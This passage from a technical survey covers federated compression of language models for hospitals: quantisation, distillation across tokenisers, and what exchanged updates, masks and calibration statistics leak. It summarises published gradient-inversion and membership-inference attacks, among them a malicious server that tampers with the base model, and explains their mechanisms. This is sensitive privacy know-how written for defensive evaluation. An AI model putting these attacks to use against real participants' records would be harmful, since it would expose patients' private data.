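If the hospitals also train the model, they can quantise it after training or prepare it for low precision as they train. Ikram and colleagues call these post-training quantisation and quantisation-aware training, but in their classification "post-training" usually means that participants round their messages after local training. The classification includes more than fifty post-training methods and only six quantisation-aware ones. Like most compression work in federated learning, these methods mainly shrink the messages.

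Quantising the finished model once is simpler. The hospitals train at full precision, run calibration text through the trained model and send the summed statistics to the server, which applies GPTQ. Ikram and colleagues put the typical loss from post-training quantisation at 1–2%, and recommend the method when participants have little computing power.

Quantisation-aware training takes more work but lets the model adjust to rounding. One round goes like this:

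1. The server sends out the full-precision weights and the rounding scale for each layer.
2. Each participant rounds a copy of the weights and measures the copy's errors on its own records.
3. It corrects the full-precision weights, not the rounded copy. Rounding turns a smooth line into a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere, which would stop training, so the software treats the slope as 1. This trick is called the straight-through estimator.
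4. The server averages the participants' changes and adds the result to the current weights.

After the last round, the server rounds the model's weights with the same scales. Ikram and colleagues' pseudocode leaves out the addition in step 4, so it would replace the model with the average change. Hospitals would need to correct it before using it. QLoRA gives some of the same benefit with less work.

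Rounding weights in every training round can do much more harm when participants' data differ. *A Full Compression Pipeline for Green Federated Learning in Communication-Constrained Environments* tested this on a small image classifier with 780,000 weights. Before each upload, participants removed a tenth of the weights and rounded the rest to a limited set of values. Each participant chose its own set for each layer. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

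| Values allowed per layer | Similar data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 80.7% | 75.6% |
| 256 | 80.6% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 80.6% | 59.4% |
| 32 | 79.2% | 45.4% |
| 16 | 70.8% | 38.4% |

The uneven setting also had 100 participants instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven data. On a collection of handwritten characters, using 32 values per layer reduced performance by only 0.1 or 0.2 points in either setting. Uneven data can therefore make repeated rounding very damaging, but the extent depends on the task.

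Several methods are designed to limit this damage. A fine-tuning method for Qwen2.5 models, also called *FedFit*, uses error feedback, in which each participant saves the error from rounding one message and adds it to the next. In *FedHQ*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose between post-training quantisation and quantisation-aware training for each participant, based on its hardware and data. On image tasks, they report accuracy up to 11.15 points higher than one earlier method and training up to 2.47 times faster than another. These are best cases, and they don't show how well the method would work on language models.

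Federated training can also produce a good full-precision model alongside a poor low-bit one. In *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Medium using quantised copies with some columns of weights hidden, to keep participants from obtaining the server's model. At 4 bits, the server's restored model scored 54.98 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, and the participants' copies scored 48.18. Ordinary federated averaging scored 56.40. At 2 bits, the restored model scored 52.14 and the copies only 24.74. The gap between the restored model and the copies was intentional, but hospitals that want a small model have to test the low-bit version they will run.

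For a language model, the hospitals should first try quantising once, after training, because this avoids repeated rounding and needs only one set of calibration statistics. If the quantised model loses too much accuracy and QLoRA doesn't recover it, quantisation-aware training is worth the extra work.

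## Distilling a smaller model from predictions or synthetic text

Pruned and quantised models keep the original model's design. If the hospitals want a much smaller model with a different design, they can train one by distillation, using each hospital's locally trained copy of the shared model as a teacher.

### One student from several teachers

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, call their version Federated Probe-Logit Distillation. The probes are the shared texts, which need no labels. Logits are the scores that a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. A round has five steps:

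1. The server sends every participant the current model.
2. Each participant trains it on its own records.
3. Each participant runs its trained model on the probes and records the logits for the token that would follow each one. A probe therefore yields one prediction, however long it is.
4. Each participant rounds its logits and sends them.
5. The server averages the logits for each probe and trains the student to match the result. The student becomes the model for the next round.

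In step 5, the server minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\bar\ell(x_l))\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_l)\big)$$

where *m* is the number of probes and ℓ̄(*x<sub>l</sub>*) holds the average logits for probe *x<sub>l</sub>*. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, *P<sub>θ</sub>* is the student's prediction, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

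### Rounding the predictions

The rounding scheme has two features that need no extra bits. One is centring, in which each participant subtracts the midpoint between its highest and lowest logit from every logit. This doesn't change the probabilities, because every logit shifts by the same amount. Logits from −110 to −50, for example, become −30 to 30 and fit on a fixed scale from −40 to 40. Without centring, they would all become −40. When Dubey and Huo left it out, more than half of the logits fell outside the scale in the first round.

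The other feature is a random offset, known as dither, which the participant adds to each logit before rounding. With *b* bits, the gap between neighbouring levels is Δ = 80/(2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1), which is 0.31 at 8 bits and 5.3 at 4 bits. The offset is a random number between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. The server generates the same offsets and subtracts them. Suppose the levels are whole numbers and two hospitals each have a logit of 0.3. Plain rounding gives 0 at both, so the average is 0. If the hospitals add 0.4 and −0.2, they send 1 and 0. The server subtracts the offsets to get 0.6 and 0.2, and the average is 0.4. The offset adds no privacy, because the server has it too.

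The errors partly cancel when the server averages, so rounding does less harm with more participants. For *K* participants and a scale from −*L* to *L*, the extra log-loss in the averaged prediction is at most

$$\frac{L^2}{6K(2^b-1)^2}$$

With four participants and *L* = 40, the limit on log-loss is 0.001 at 8 bits and 0.30 at 4 bits. Because log-loss is the logarithm of perplexity, these limits correspond to about 0.1% and 35% in perplexity. They apply to the average that the student learns from, not to the student itself.

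### What eight bits cost

Dubey and Huo trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text divided among four simulated participants. They used 2,048 probes and five rounds. The table gives average perplexity over three runs and the total upload from all participants.

| What participants sent | Bits per number | Perplexity | Total upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original GPT-2) | – | 59.15 | – |
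| Predictions | 32 | 43.57 | 8.2 GB |
| Predictions | 8 | 44.22 | 2.1 GB |
| Predictions | 4 | 43.33 | 1.0 GB |
| Predictions | 2 | 65.88 | 0.5 GB |
| All weights | 32 | 30.76 | 10.0 GB |
| LoRA adapters | 8 | 32.23 | 0.006 GB |

The small gap between 8 and 32 bits disappeared with more runs. Over ten runs, the 8-bit student's perplexity averaged 0.23 lower than the 32-bit student's, with a 95% interval from 0.79 lower to 0.33 higher. Using 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.86 after the first round but made no detectable difference by the fifth. The random offset was essential at 2 bits, where perplexity without it was 6,324. Results were similar for a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights and for news articles.

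The same paper also tests Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on question answering, without distillation. Four participants each held example questions from a different high-school subject. They used the model to score four possible answers to each test question, and the server returned every answer that passed a threshold. The threshold was set so that the returned answers would include the correct one about 90% of the time. Rounding the scores to 8 bits changed that rate by about 0.1 percentage points. This result is only weak evidence of how many bits a Qwen student would need.

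Sharing predictions worked much worse than sharing weights when all the participants used the same model. Averaging 8-bit adapters gave a perplexity 12 points lower than sharing 8-bit predictions did, and required about 1/350 as much uploaded data. Dubey and Huo recommend exchanging weights or adapters in that situation. Predictions are useful when the participants' models have different designs and the server can't average their weights. Two GPT-2 and two GPT-Neo participants trained a student with a perplexity of 47.69, compared with 45.52 for four GPT-2 participants under the same procedure.

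The student in these experiments was also as large as the GPT-2 teachers, so the experiments merged models without making them smaller. A test of compression could use the 355-million-weight GPT-2 as teacher and the 124-million-weight version as student. The closest evidence on compression comes from *FedVP* (2026), in which participants share verifiers, models that check candidate answers. Distilling the whole pool into one verifier kept performance about the same, so a participant needs to run only one model.

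Hospitals that share an open model have a simpler option. They can average adapters as before, merge the result into the full model and let one hospital distil it into a smaller student. This uses a single teacher, and no hospital has to share its predictions.

### How large the messages are

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a prediction takes about 50 kB at one byte per vocabulary entry. Predictions for a million tokens take about 50 GB, which would take over an hour to upload at 12.5 MB a second. Dubey and Huo keep the message to 103 MB per participant per round by sending one prediction for each of 2,048 probes. The message size doesn't depend on the model's number of weights, but it grows with the vocabulary, and LLaMA-3's is about two and a half times as large as GPT-2's.

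Given these numbers, a federation could not train a student from scratch this way. Predictions for the roughly 200 billion tokens that the two students of LLaMA-3.1-8B needed would take up about 10 million GB, even with GPT-2's smaller vocabulary, and each hospital would need roughly 25 years to upload them. The federation would have to start from a small pretrained model or a pruned version of the large one, and use the predictions only to adapt it.

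Participants can also send only the most likely tokens for each prediction. A hundred tokens at three bytes each, two for the token's number and one for its score, take 300 bytes per prediction, or 0.3 GB per million predictions. This loses some accuracy because training on only the top few probabilities gives the student a biased picture of the teacher, according to a proof cited by Dubey and Huo.

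### The shared text has to resemble the private text

The student learns only from the teachers' predictions on the probes. If no probe mentions newborns, the student learns little from a children's hospital's data on them. Dubey and Huo drew their probes from the same Wikipedia collection as the participants' data, which is close to ideal. In a small synthetic experiment, they made the probes less representative, so that some contexts were up to four times rarer among the probes than in the target data. With 256 probes, the student's error rose by 22.5%, and quadrupling the probes brought it almost back to its original level. More probes can therefore make up for a moderate mismatch, but not for subjects that are missing altogether.

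Other methods also rely on shared text. *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) gives the server and the participants the same unlabelled set. *Who to Trust?* (2025) studies classifiers whose owners each have data for only some categories, and assumes the public data covers every category. The hospitals could use published case reports or model-written notes, as they could for calibration, but they would have to check that these resemble their own text.

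Averaging can also override a specialist, as it did with pruning votes. Suppose that, after a certain phrase, a children's hospital's model gives one drug a probability of 0.9 and an alternative 0.1, while the models at nine general hospitals reverse those probabilities. Averaging the logits gives the first drug a probability of only about 0.15, even if the phrase occurs almost exclusively in children's notes. Weighting each hospital by its experience with similar text might help, but hospitals would have to reveal something about their records to do this.

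*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) shows that a server can infer participants' private models from their logits. The next section covers this risk.

### Models with different tokenisers

Models from different families use tokenisers that split text into different tokens. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structure-Agnostic Co-Tuning Framework for LLMs and SLMs in Cloud-Edge Systems*, give the example "I utilize the map to travel." Qwen's tokeniser keeps "utilize" whole, while Llama's splits it into "util" and "ize". From there on, the two models' predictions no longer correspond by position. The vocabularies also differ, and *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* cites an overlap as low as 6%. *CSD* (2026) explains that a server comparing such predictions has to match both the positions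 in the text and the possible next tokens.

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reviews the existing remedies, and most of them lose information:

- **Matching similar tokens.** This pairs each token with the nearest one in the other sequence, such as "util" with "utilize". The pairing is only approximate.
- **Sorting the probabilities.** This compares the two models' highest probabilities, then their second highest, and so on, without checking which tokens they belong to. If the teacher gives "fever" 0.7 and "cough" 0.2, a student with the two reversed would match it perfectly.
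- **Using shared tokens only.** This gives the student no guidance on the rest of its vocabulary.

Newer methods handle differing vocabularies better. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, compare models through bytes, the units in which computers store text. Their method was competitive with more complex ones on models of 1 to 8 billion weights but did not consistently outperform them, and they still call the problem open. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026), in *X-Token*, link tokens in the two vocabularies through spelling rules. Their method had the highest average accuracy in all four teacher–student pairings they tested, and adding complementary teachers raised it by another 1.30 points. This gain is encouraging for a federation, whose teachers would also know different things, but the teachers tested did not belong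 to separate organisations with private data.

The hospitals can avoid the whole problem by choosing a student from the same model family as the teachers, with the same tokeniser.

### Sending written answers

Participants can also exchange ordinary text, which works with any tokeniser. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp, 2026), each participant fine-tunes its own model and uses it to answer 500 public prompts. For each prompt, the server groups answers with similar meanings and picks the most typical answer from the largest group. The participants then train their models on the chosen answers and their own data.

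Text is far smaller than logits. Five hundred answers of 128 tokens take about 128 kB at two bytes per token, while the logits for the same tokens would take 3.2 GB with GPT-2's vocabulary. On LLaMA-7B, the method scored 54.4 on an instruction-following test, compared with 53.3 for the best method that averaged adapters and 54.2 for pooled training. Its total traffic was 0.006 GB, while that adapter method's was 20.6 GB.

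The main comparison has no local-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the score came from the exchange. The public prompts also came from the same collection as the private data. Results got worse with very few prompts, or with chat conversations instead of instructions. Choosing the largest group of answers could again leave out the children's hospital.

Written answers also carry less information than logits, because they show only the token the teacher chose and not the probabilities of the alternatives. *TokAlign* (2025) converted models to a shared vocabulary, after which training on full predictions significantly outperformed training on written answers. Text is easier to use when the models have different tokenisers, but logits are better when the tokenisers match and the upload size is manageable.

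The method leaves every participant's model at its original size. The server could train a small student on the chosen answers, but that would be a further step.

### Synthetic questions from a larger model

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PPC-GPT*, start with an organisation that has private questions and answers but can't compress a large model on its own computers:

1. The participant randomly alters its questions to hide their content and sends them to the server, without the answers.
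2. LLaMA-3-70B, running on the server, writes new questions based on the altered ones. It answers each new question three times, and the server discards the question if the answers disagree. It also writes a rationale, an explanation of the reasoning behind the answer.
3. The server runs this text through the model it wants to shrink and measures how much each layer changes its input. It uses 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, so a layer that changes almost nothing scores near zero. It calculates one score for answers and one for rationales and adds them.
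4. The server deletes the lowest-scoring layers and retrains the remaining ones to produce both the answers and the rationales.
5. The participant retrains the smaller model on its real data.

The table shows accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B on five public question collections that stand in for private data. In the "real data" column, the participant prunes the model with its private questions and then fine-tunes it. In the "private generator" column, the participant trains a small text generator with differential privacy and uses the generated text for pruning. Pruning removed about 30% of the weights in each case.

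| Test | Full model, fine-tuned | Pruned with real data | Pruned with private generator | PPC-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.6 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 80.3 | 77.9 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| ARC, easy | 82.9 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| ARC, challenge | 60.0 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 62.2 |
| Financial sentiment | 68.9 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 72.7 |

PPC-GPT also beat pruning on real data in all five tests with OPT-6.7B, by 8 to 18 points. The advantage came from step 4, which retrains the pruned model on text written by a model ten times larger. Without this step, PPC-GPT scored 77.9 on OpenBookQA and 79.7 on the easier ARC questions, the same as pruning on real data. On OPT-6.7B it was ahead by only 0.5 and 1.4 points. The synthetic questions were thus as good as real ones for choosing which layers to prune. A fairer baseline would prune on real data and then train on the same synthetic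 text.

The private questions may have mattered little for choosing which layers to delete. On LLaMA-2-7B, deleting the last layers needs no data and did as well, with 79.9 on OpenBookQA and 83.9 on the easier ARC questions. On OPT-6.7B, however, measuring the layers raised scores by 4 to 6 points. The strength of the privacy protection also hardly mattered, as LLaMA-2-7B scored between 79.6 and 80.1 on OpenBookQA across all four settings. A useful test would be to have the 70-billion-parameter model write questions without any private examples.

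The participant's real data mattered much more in the final step. It raised the LLaMA-2-7B score on OpenBookQA from 67.1 to 79.9, and the OPT-6.7B score from 36.3 to 52.1. Deeper pruning lowered the LLaMA-2-7B score to 74.4 with half the weights removed and to 35.3 with 70% removed.

### What PPC-GPT protects, and whether it is a collaboration

Fan and colleagues set epsilon, the number that limits how much the altered text can depend on the original, to 3. They define the guarantee for two datasets that differ in "a single data sample", but they don't say whether a sample is a word or a whole question. The difference is large. The mechanism picks a replacement *y* for an input *x* with probability proportional to

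$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,u(x,y)}{2\Delta u}\right)$$

where *u* scores how suitable the replacement is and Δ*u* is the most that score can change when the input changes. The text-sanitising methods that Fan and colleagues cite apply this kind of choice one word at a time. If PPC-GPT does the same, epsilon is 3 for each word, and a 20-word question has a total of up to 60. An epsilon of 3 means that changing the input can make any output at most about 20 times more likely. With 60, the factor is about 10<sup>26</sup>, which is no limit in practice.

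If the guarantee covers whole questions, it is much stronger, but a patient who appears in five of them could still have a total privacy loss of up to 15. The guarantee also covers only what the participant sends to the server. It doesn't cover the finished model, because step 5 uses the real data without noise. That matters if the participant wants to share the model with other hospitals.

The experiments with PPC-GPT, which is called a federated framework, involve only one participant and one server. The participant supplies all the private data, and the server supplies a large model and computing power. This is closer to outsourced compression, with some protection for the customer's data, than to collaboration between organisations. The method could combine knowledge from several hospitals if each sent altered questions and the server pruned and retrained one model on all the resulting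 text, but the experiments don't test whether that model would be better than one made for a single hospital.

### Small and large models that teach each other

Distillation can also run in both directions. In *FedCoLLM* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), each participant has a copy of a small model, and the server has both that model and a large one. Participants train LoRA adapters for the small model on their own data and send them to the server, which averages them. The server then trains both models on its own labelled dataset and to match each other's predictions. Participants receive the improved small adapter and repeat the process. Each adapter they send has only about 0.24% as many parameters as the small model.

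With four participants, LLaMA-2-1.3B scored 56.1% on CommonsenseQA after local training alone, 56.8% with ordinary federated averaging and 57.7% with FedCoLLM. On three other tests, FedCoLLM beat local training by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The server's LLaMA-2-7B rose from 39.5% before training to 67.1%, close to the 69.0% it reached with pooled data. Some of that gain must come from the server's own labelled data, so it doesn't show how much the participants contributed.

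FedCoLLM used small and large models from the same family. Liu and colleagues' method allows different families by adding an intermediary, a small model that the server distils from its large one. Each participant trains this intermediary alongside its own model, and the two learn from each other's predictions. Participants share only the intermediary's adapters. To compare predictions, the method pairs similar tokens, keeps the highest logits and combines the rest into one value.

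The test used three participants and a server, each with a different model. The table gives Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, on varied tasks divided unevenly among the participants.

| Model | Local-only | FedCoLLM | Go-between method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-1.1B | 39.9 | 32.6 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA-2-1.3B | 38.7 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-J-6B (server) | 53.5 | 51.4 | 59.2 |

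Three of the four models did worse with FedCoLLM than when trained alone, though FedCoLLM wasn't designed for mixed model families. The go-between method improved all four, and its Rouge-L gains for participants ranged from 0.3 to 12.5 points across both test collections. However, Bloom's exact-match score on a knowledge test was 31.0 with the method and 31.5 without it. When all three participants used Bloom, the method also did worse than local training on the varied tasks, scoring 36.8 against 39.9.

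A larger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation* (2026) argues that small models can't learn everything a large model has learned, so its framework selects training examples to suit each pair of models.

Both co-training methods improve existing small models, and hospitals can also start from one. LLaMA-2-1.3B, for example, is a publicly available pruned model. In the FedCoLLM experiments, one participant training it alone came within 1.6 points of the full system on CommonsenseQA. A hospital should therefore fine-tune an existing small model on its own records and check how well it performs before building a distillation pipeline.

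## What the exchanged messages and the finished model reveal

An observer who knows the model and the procedure can sometimes reconstruct the text behind a hospital's message. How much they can recover depends on the observer, the kind of message and the amount of text that went into it.

### The observers

| Observer | What it sees | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Each participant's messages and the shared model | Follows the procedure, but analyses everything it receives |
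| Malicious server | The same | Also alters the models it sends out, so that the replies contain more |
| Another participant | The combined result and its own message | Subtracts its own contribution |
| Anyone who receives the finished model | The final weights, or only the model's answers | Compares the model with the public original |

Other participants see less than the server, but in a small federation they can still learn a lot. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the average to get the other's exact update. In the earlier example, three hospitals returned 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55 for one weight, and the weighted average was 0.51. The smallest hospital can work out that the other two averaged 0.50, but not what either one sent. The same subtraction works on calibration sums if the server returns the totals.

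The two main kinds of attack are gradient inversion, in which the observer reconstructs training text from an update, and membership inference, in which the observer already has a record and tests whether a participant's data included it. Confirming that a record was included can be damaging by itself. If a hospital trained on letters from its psychiatric clinic, finding that someone's letter is in the data shows that they were a patient there.

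Researchers often score membership tests by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Why an update contains its inputs

During training, the software computes a gradient, which measures how much the training error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, the gradient is

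$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=\sum_{t}e_t\,x_t^{\top}$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the layer's input for token *t*, a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The error signal *e<sub>t</sub>* measures how the training error changes with each of the layer's outputs. Every row of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs.

Suppose the text has one token, whose input to the layer is (1, 3, 2), and the layer has two outputs, with error signals of 0.5 and −0.2. The rows of the gradient are then (0.5, 1.5, 1.0) and (−0.2, −0.6, −0.4). Both are multiples of (1, 3, 2), so the server can recover the input except for its scale.

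With several tokens, the gradient's rows mix the inputs but stay within the space the inputs span. For example, two inputs of three numbers each span a plane, and a random third input almost never lies on it. *DAGER* (2024) proves that the gradient spans the same space as the inputs if there are fewer tokens than numbers in each input and the error signals are linearly independent. An observer can therefore check whether a guess at the text fits the update.

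Guessing is practical because text consists of tokens from a fixed list (128,256 in LLaMA-3.1), and the model turns each token into a known vector before the first layer. Each input to the second layer also depends on the tokens before it, so the attack can put the tokens in order.

### Recovering text from full updates

*DAGER* shows experimentally that this works for an honest-but-curious server observing ordinary training. On LLaMA-2-7B, the attack recovered 98% to nearly 100% of the words from updates that each covered 128 short sentences. It also recovered a 512-token legal text perfectly from a GPT-2 update.

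The attack's token limit depends on the length of the model's input vectors. GPT-2's have only 768 numbers, and on film reviews the attack recovered 98.0% of the words from 32 sentences at a time but 2.8% from 64. Larger models have longer input vectors, so they expose more text. Eight 500-token discharge letters contain 4,000 tokens, just under the limit for a model with 4,096-number input vectors.

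Federated averaging combines many training steps in one update, but the update can still reveal the training text because it is a sum of gradients and the inputs to the first layer stay the same from step to step. After ten passes over 16 film-review sentences, with four sentences per step, the attack recovered 95.4% of the words. A hospital that trained on 1,000 letters before sending an update would combine about 500,000 tokens, far more than these tests covered.

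*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack that weakens the protection larger batches give. The attack uses the structure of the model's attention layers to find likely tokens and assembles them into candidate sentences. It then looks for the few candidates whose combined gradients best match the observed one. Li and Li tested it on GPT-J-6B with film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-L scores against the original text.

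| Reviews in the update | *DAGER* attack | *SOMP* attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

The *DAGER* attack recovered some meaningful text from as many as 128 reviews, and it also worked on updates from federated averaging. Its mistakes can look convincing. With four texts in the update, it turned a complaint about a film's "lack of choreography" into one about its "lack of money". A reconstructed discharge letter could attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient.

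### Adapters and tampered models

Both attacks are strongest when participants send gradients for the model's own weights. A federation that trains LoRA adapters shares only *A* and *B*, and the gradient for *A* is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=\sum_t (B^{\top}e_t)\,x_t^{\top}$$

The gradient for the adapter matrix *A* still contains the inputs, but *A* has only as many rows as the adapter's rank, so a rank-16 adapter reveals at most 16 combinations of them. The *DAGER* attack therefore works only when there are fewer tokens than the rank. It recovered about 95% of the text from four film-review sentences on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but at rank 256. At rank 16, the limit is about one short sentence. Training also normally starts with *B* at zero, which makes the gradient for *A* zero in the first step.

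A malicious server can get around this limit. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) study a server that gives participants a tampered base model and tampered adapters. The changes make each column of *B*'s gradient carry mostly one token. Different layers expose different tokens, so a low rank no longer protects the text. The attack did as well with rank 2 and several layers as with rank 16 and one layer.

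At rank 4, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from three of the four models tested, all of them older text classifiers. On the fourth, BERT-large, ROUGE-L was between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. Recovery fell as more texts went into one update:

| Texts in the update | Tokens recovered, across five collections |
|---|---|
| 8 | 98–100% |
| 16 | 86–91% |
| 32 | 60–66% |
| 64 | 42–52% |

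The attack works only if participants accept the server's copy of the base model and don't notice in time that the tampering has ruined its accuracy. Sami and colleagues argue that one round is enough, so the server may have the text before anyone notices. Hospitals that download an open model directly from its publisher avoid this attack. The server could still tamper with the adapters it returns each round, but the attack requires tampering with the base model too.

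### Testing whether an update used a record

Membership inference requires less information from an update than reconstruction does. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that an honest-but-curious server already has the record it is testing. The server runs the record through the shared model and measures how much of the resulting input to a trained layer lies outside the space that the participant's gradient spans. If almost none of it does, the record was probably in the batch.

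The tests covered four models, from BERT-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, with 16 records in each update. The attack's AUC was 1.0 on two collections of short sentences, 0.88 to 0.94 on short business reviews, and 0.73 to 0.87 on long film reviews. Seven earlier attacks stayed below 0.76 in every case. The result didn't depend on the number of participants, since the server examines each one's message separately. It also didn't weaken as training went on, because the link between gradient and input is algebraic and doesn't depend on memorisation.

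The attack works only for an exact copy of the record, not for a similar letter about the same patient. The trained parts of the model were also much larger than the adapters the hospitals would use. In the Qwen model, the module that Deng and colleagues call LoRA had 2,560 neurons, 160 times as many as a rank-16 adapter. They found that larger modules leak more. A rank-16 adapter reveals too few combinations to test a letter of several hundred tokens this way, though Deng and colleagues didn't try one.

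The paper's abstract describes the attack as effective "even under strong differential privacy defenses", but the results are less clear-cut. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the attack's AUC on BERT-Base to between 0.52 and 0.58. It also cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 51%, so it was not a usable defence.

### Whether smaller messages leak less

Participants often shrink their updates to save bandwidth, and this can reduce leakage as a side effect. Deng and colleagues had participants send only the largest tenth of the values in each update. The attack's AUC on BERT-Base fell from 1.0 to 0.55 with 16 records in the update, but it was still 0.95 with one record. When participants sent only the largest thousandth, the AUC was 0.51 with 16 records and 0.61 with one.

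Earlier work on other models supports similar conclusions. *Towards Sparsified Federated Neuroimaging Models via Weight Pruning* (2022) suggests that pruning brain-imaging models during federated training reduces communication, running costs and privacy leakage. *PriPrune* (2023) measures the leakage from pruned models and proposes a pruning method that balances privacy and accuracy. It also suggests combining pruning with differential privacy and secure aggregation rather than replacing them with it.

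Modest rounding gives no visible protection. The *DAGER* attack still recovered over 99% of the words from 32 texts when LLaMA-3.1-8B used 16-bit numbers.

### What a pruning mask reveals

A mask seems much safer than an update because it has only one bit per weight. But the server knows the weights, and each bit in a Wanda mask records a comparison. If a hospital removed weight *j* and kept weight *k* in the same row *i*, then weight *j* had the lower score, or an equal one:

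$$|W_{ij}|\,n_j\le|W_{ik}|\,n_k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{n_j}{n_k}\le\frac{|W_{ik}|}{|W_{ij}|}$$

Here *n<sub>j</sub>* is the norm of input *j* on the hospital's text. The server has every part of the comparison except these norms.

In the earlier four-weight example, the first hospital removed a weight of 0.5 on input 2 and kept a weight of 0.3 on input 3. The server can conclude that the ratio of input 3's norm to input 2's was at least 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. If the hospital also keeps a weight of 0.9 on input 2 and removes a weight of 0.2 on input 3 in another row, the server can conclude that the ratio, whose true value was 4, was at most 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

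A real layer can have 4,096 rows that share the same inputs, so the server gets thousands of inequalities about the same norms. These can't reveal the overall scale, because doubling every norm would leave the mask unchanged. But they should narrow down the ratios enough for the server to closely approximate the hospital's column sums, up to that scale, from a Wanda mask. Sending masks instead of sums therefore adds little privacy and makes the result less accurate.

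The exception is a mask made by comparing weights within each column, which reveals nothing about the records because it doesn't depend on them.

FedSpaLLM's messages reveal more than a mask would because they include SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights. In the earlier two-weight example, the first hospital removed the weight of 0.3 and raised the other from 0.5 to 0.8. From this change, the server can tell that the two inputs were always equal in that hospital's text. The second hospital instead lowered the 0.5 weight to 0.2, which shows that its inputs were exact opposites.

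These conclusions follow from the formulas. The text-recovery experiments described above used gradients, not masks, so they don't show how much of a clinical record someone could reconstruct from a mask.

### What calibration statistics reveal

The product matrices for SparseGPT and GPTQ reveal much more. If the calibration text has one token, the matrix is *xx*<sup>⊤</sup>, and the server can recover *x* except for its sign. In the earlier example, the second hospital's matrix had rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its input must have been (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

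With more tokens, the matrix reveals the space that the inputs span, just as a gradient does. Because no error signals are involved, the only condition is that there are fewer tokens than numbers in each input. In LLaMA-7B, most inputs have 4,096 numbers, so a single 2,048-token passage is well below the limit. Five passages, or 10,240 tokens, are still below the limit for the inputs with 11,008 numbers. A server that had a candidate letter could then run the kind of membership test that Deng and colleagues applied to gradients. A standard 128-passage sample would normally fill the whole space, and the test would not work.

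A large sample doesn't protect the first layer, however. In models such as LLaMA, the input to that layer depends only on the token, not on its position. The product matrix is therefore a sum over the vocabulary, in which each token's fixed contribution is multiplied by the number of times that token occurs.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a hospital's matrix has rows (5, 2) and (2, 4). Only the token (1, 1) adds to the off-diagonal entry, which is 2, so it occurred twice. The token (1, 0) therefore occurred three times and the token (0, 1) twice. With only the column sums of the inputs, 5 and 4, the server couldn't tell these counts from four other possibilities, such as five of the first token, four of the second and none of the third.

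For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first layer's product matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the server would have far more equations than unknowns. In principle, it could work out how often every token appears in the calibration text, unless rounding errors are too large or some tokens' contributions are combinations of others. Token counts don't give word order, but they could show that a hospital's sample mentions a rare drug or an unusual surname. The 4,096 column sums would usually fit many different sets of token counts, though a very short text might still be identifiable.

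This calculation is a reason, besides their smaller size, to prefer Wanda's column sums to product matrices, though it is not a demonstrated attack. Researchers could easily test whether such an attack works by computing the matrices on public medical text and trying to recover the counts. If the server receives only the total from all the hospitals, that total can reveal information only about their combined text.

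### Predictions and generated text

A hospital's predictions come from a model trained on its records, so a server that infers this model from its logits may also learn what the model has memorised. A malicious server could also include the opening of a suspected record in the shared texts and check whether the hospital's model gives an unusually high probability to the record's next word. Logits make this easier than written answers do, because they include the probability of every possible next token.

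Written answers and synthetic text can still repeat training data. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) points out that language models can reproduce memorised passages word for word, including names and addresses. Someone checking the text before the hospital sends it would catch a full name but might miss a rare combination of age, illness and date that could identify a patient.

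### What the finished model reveals

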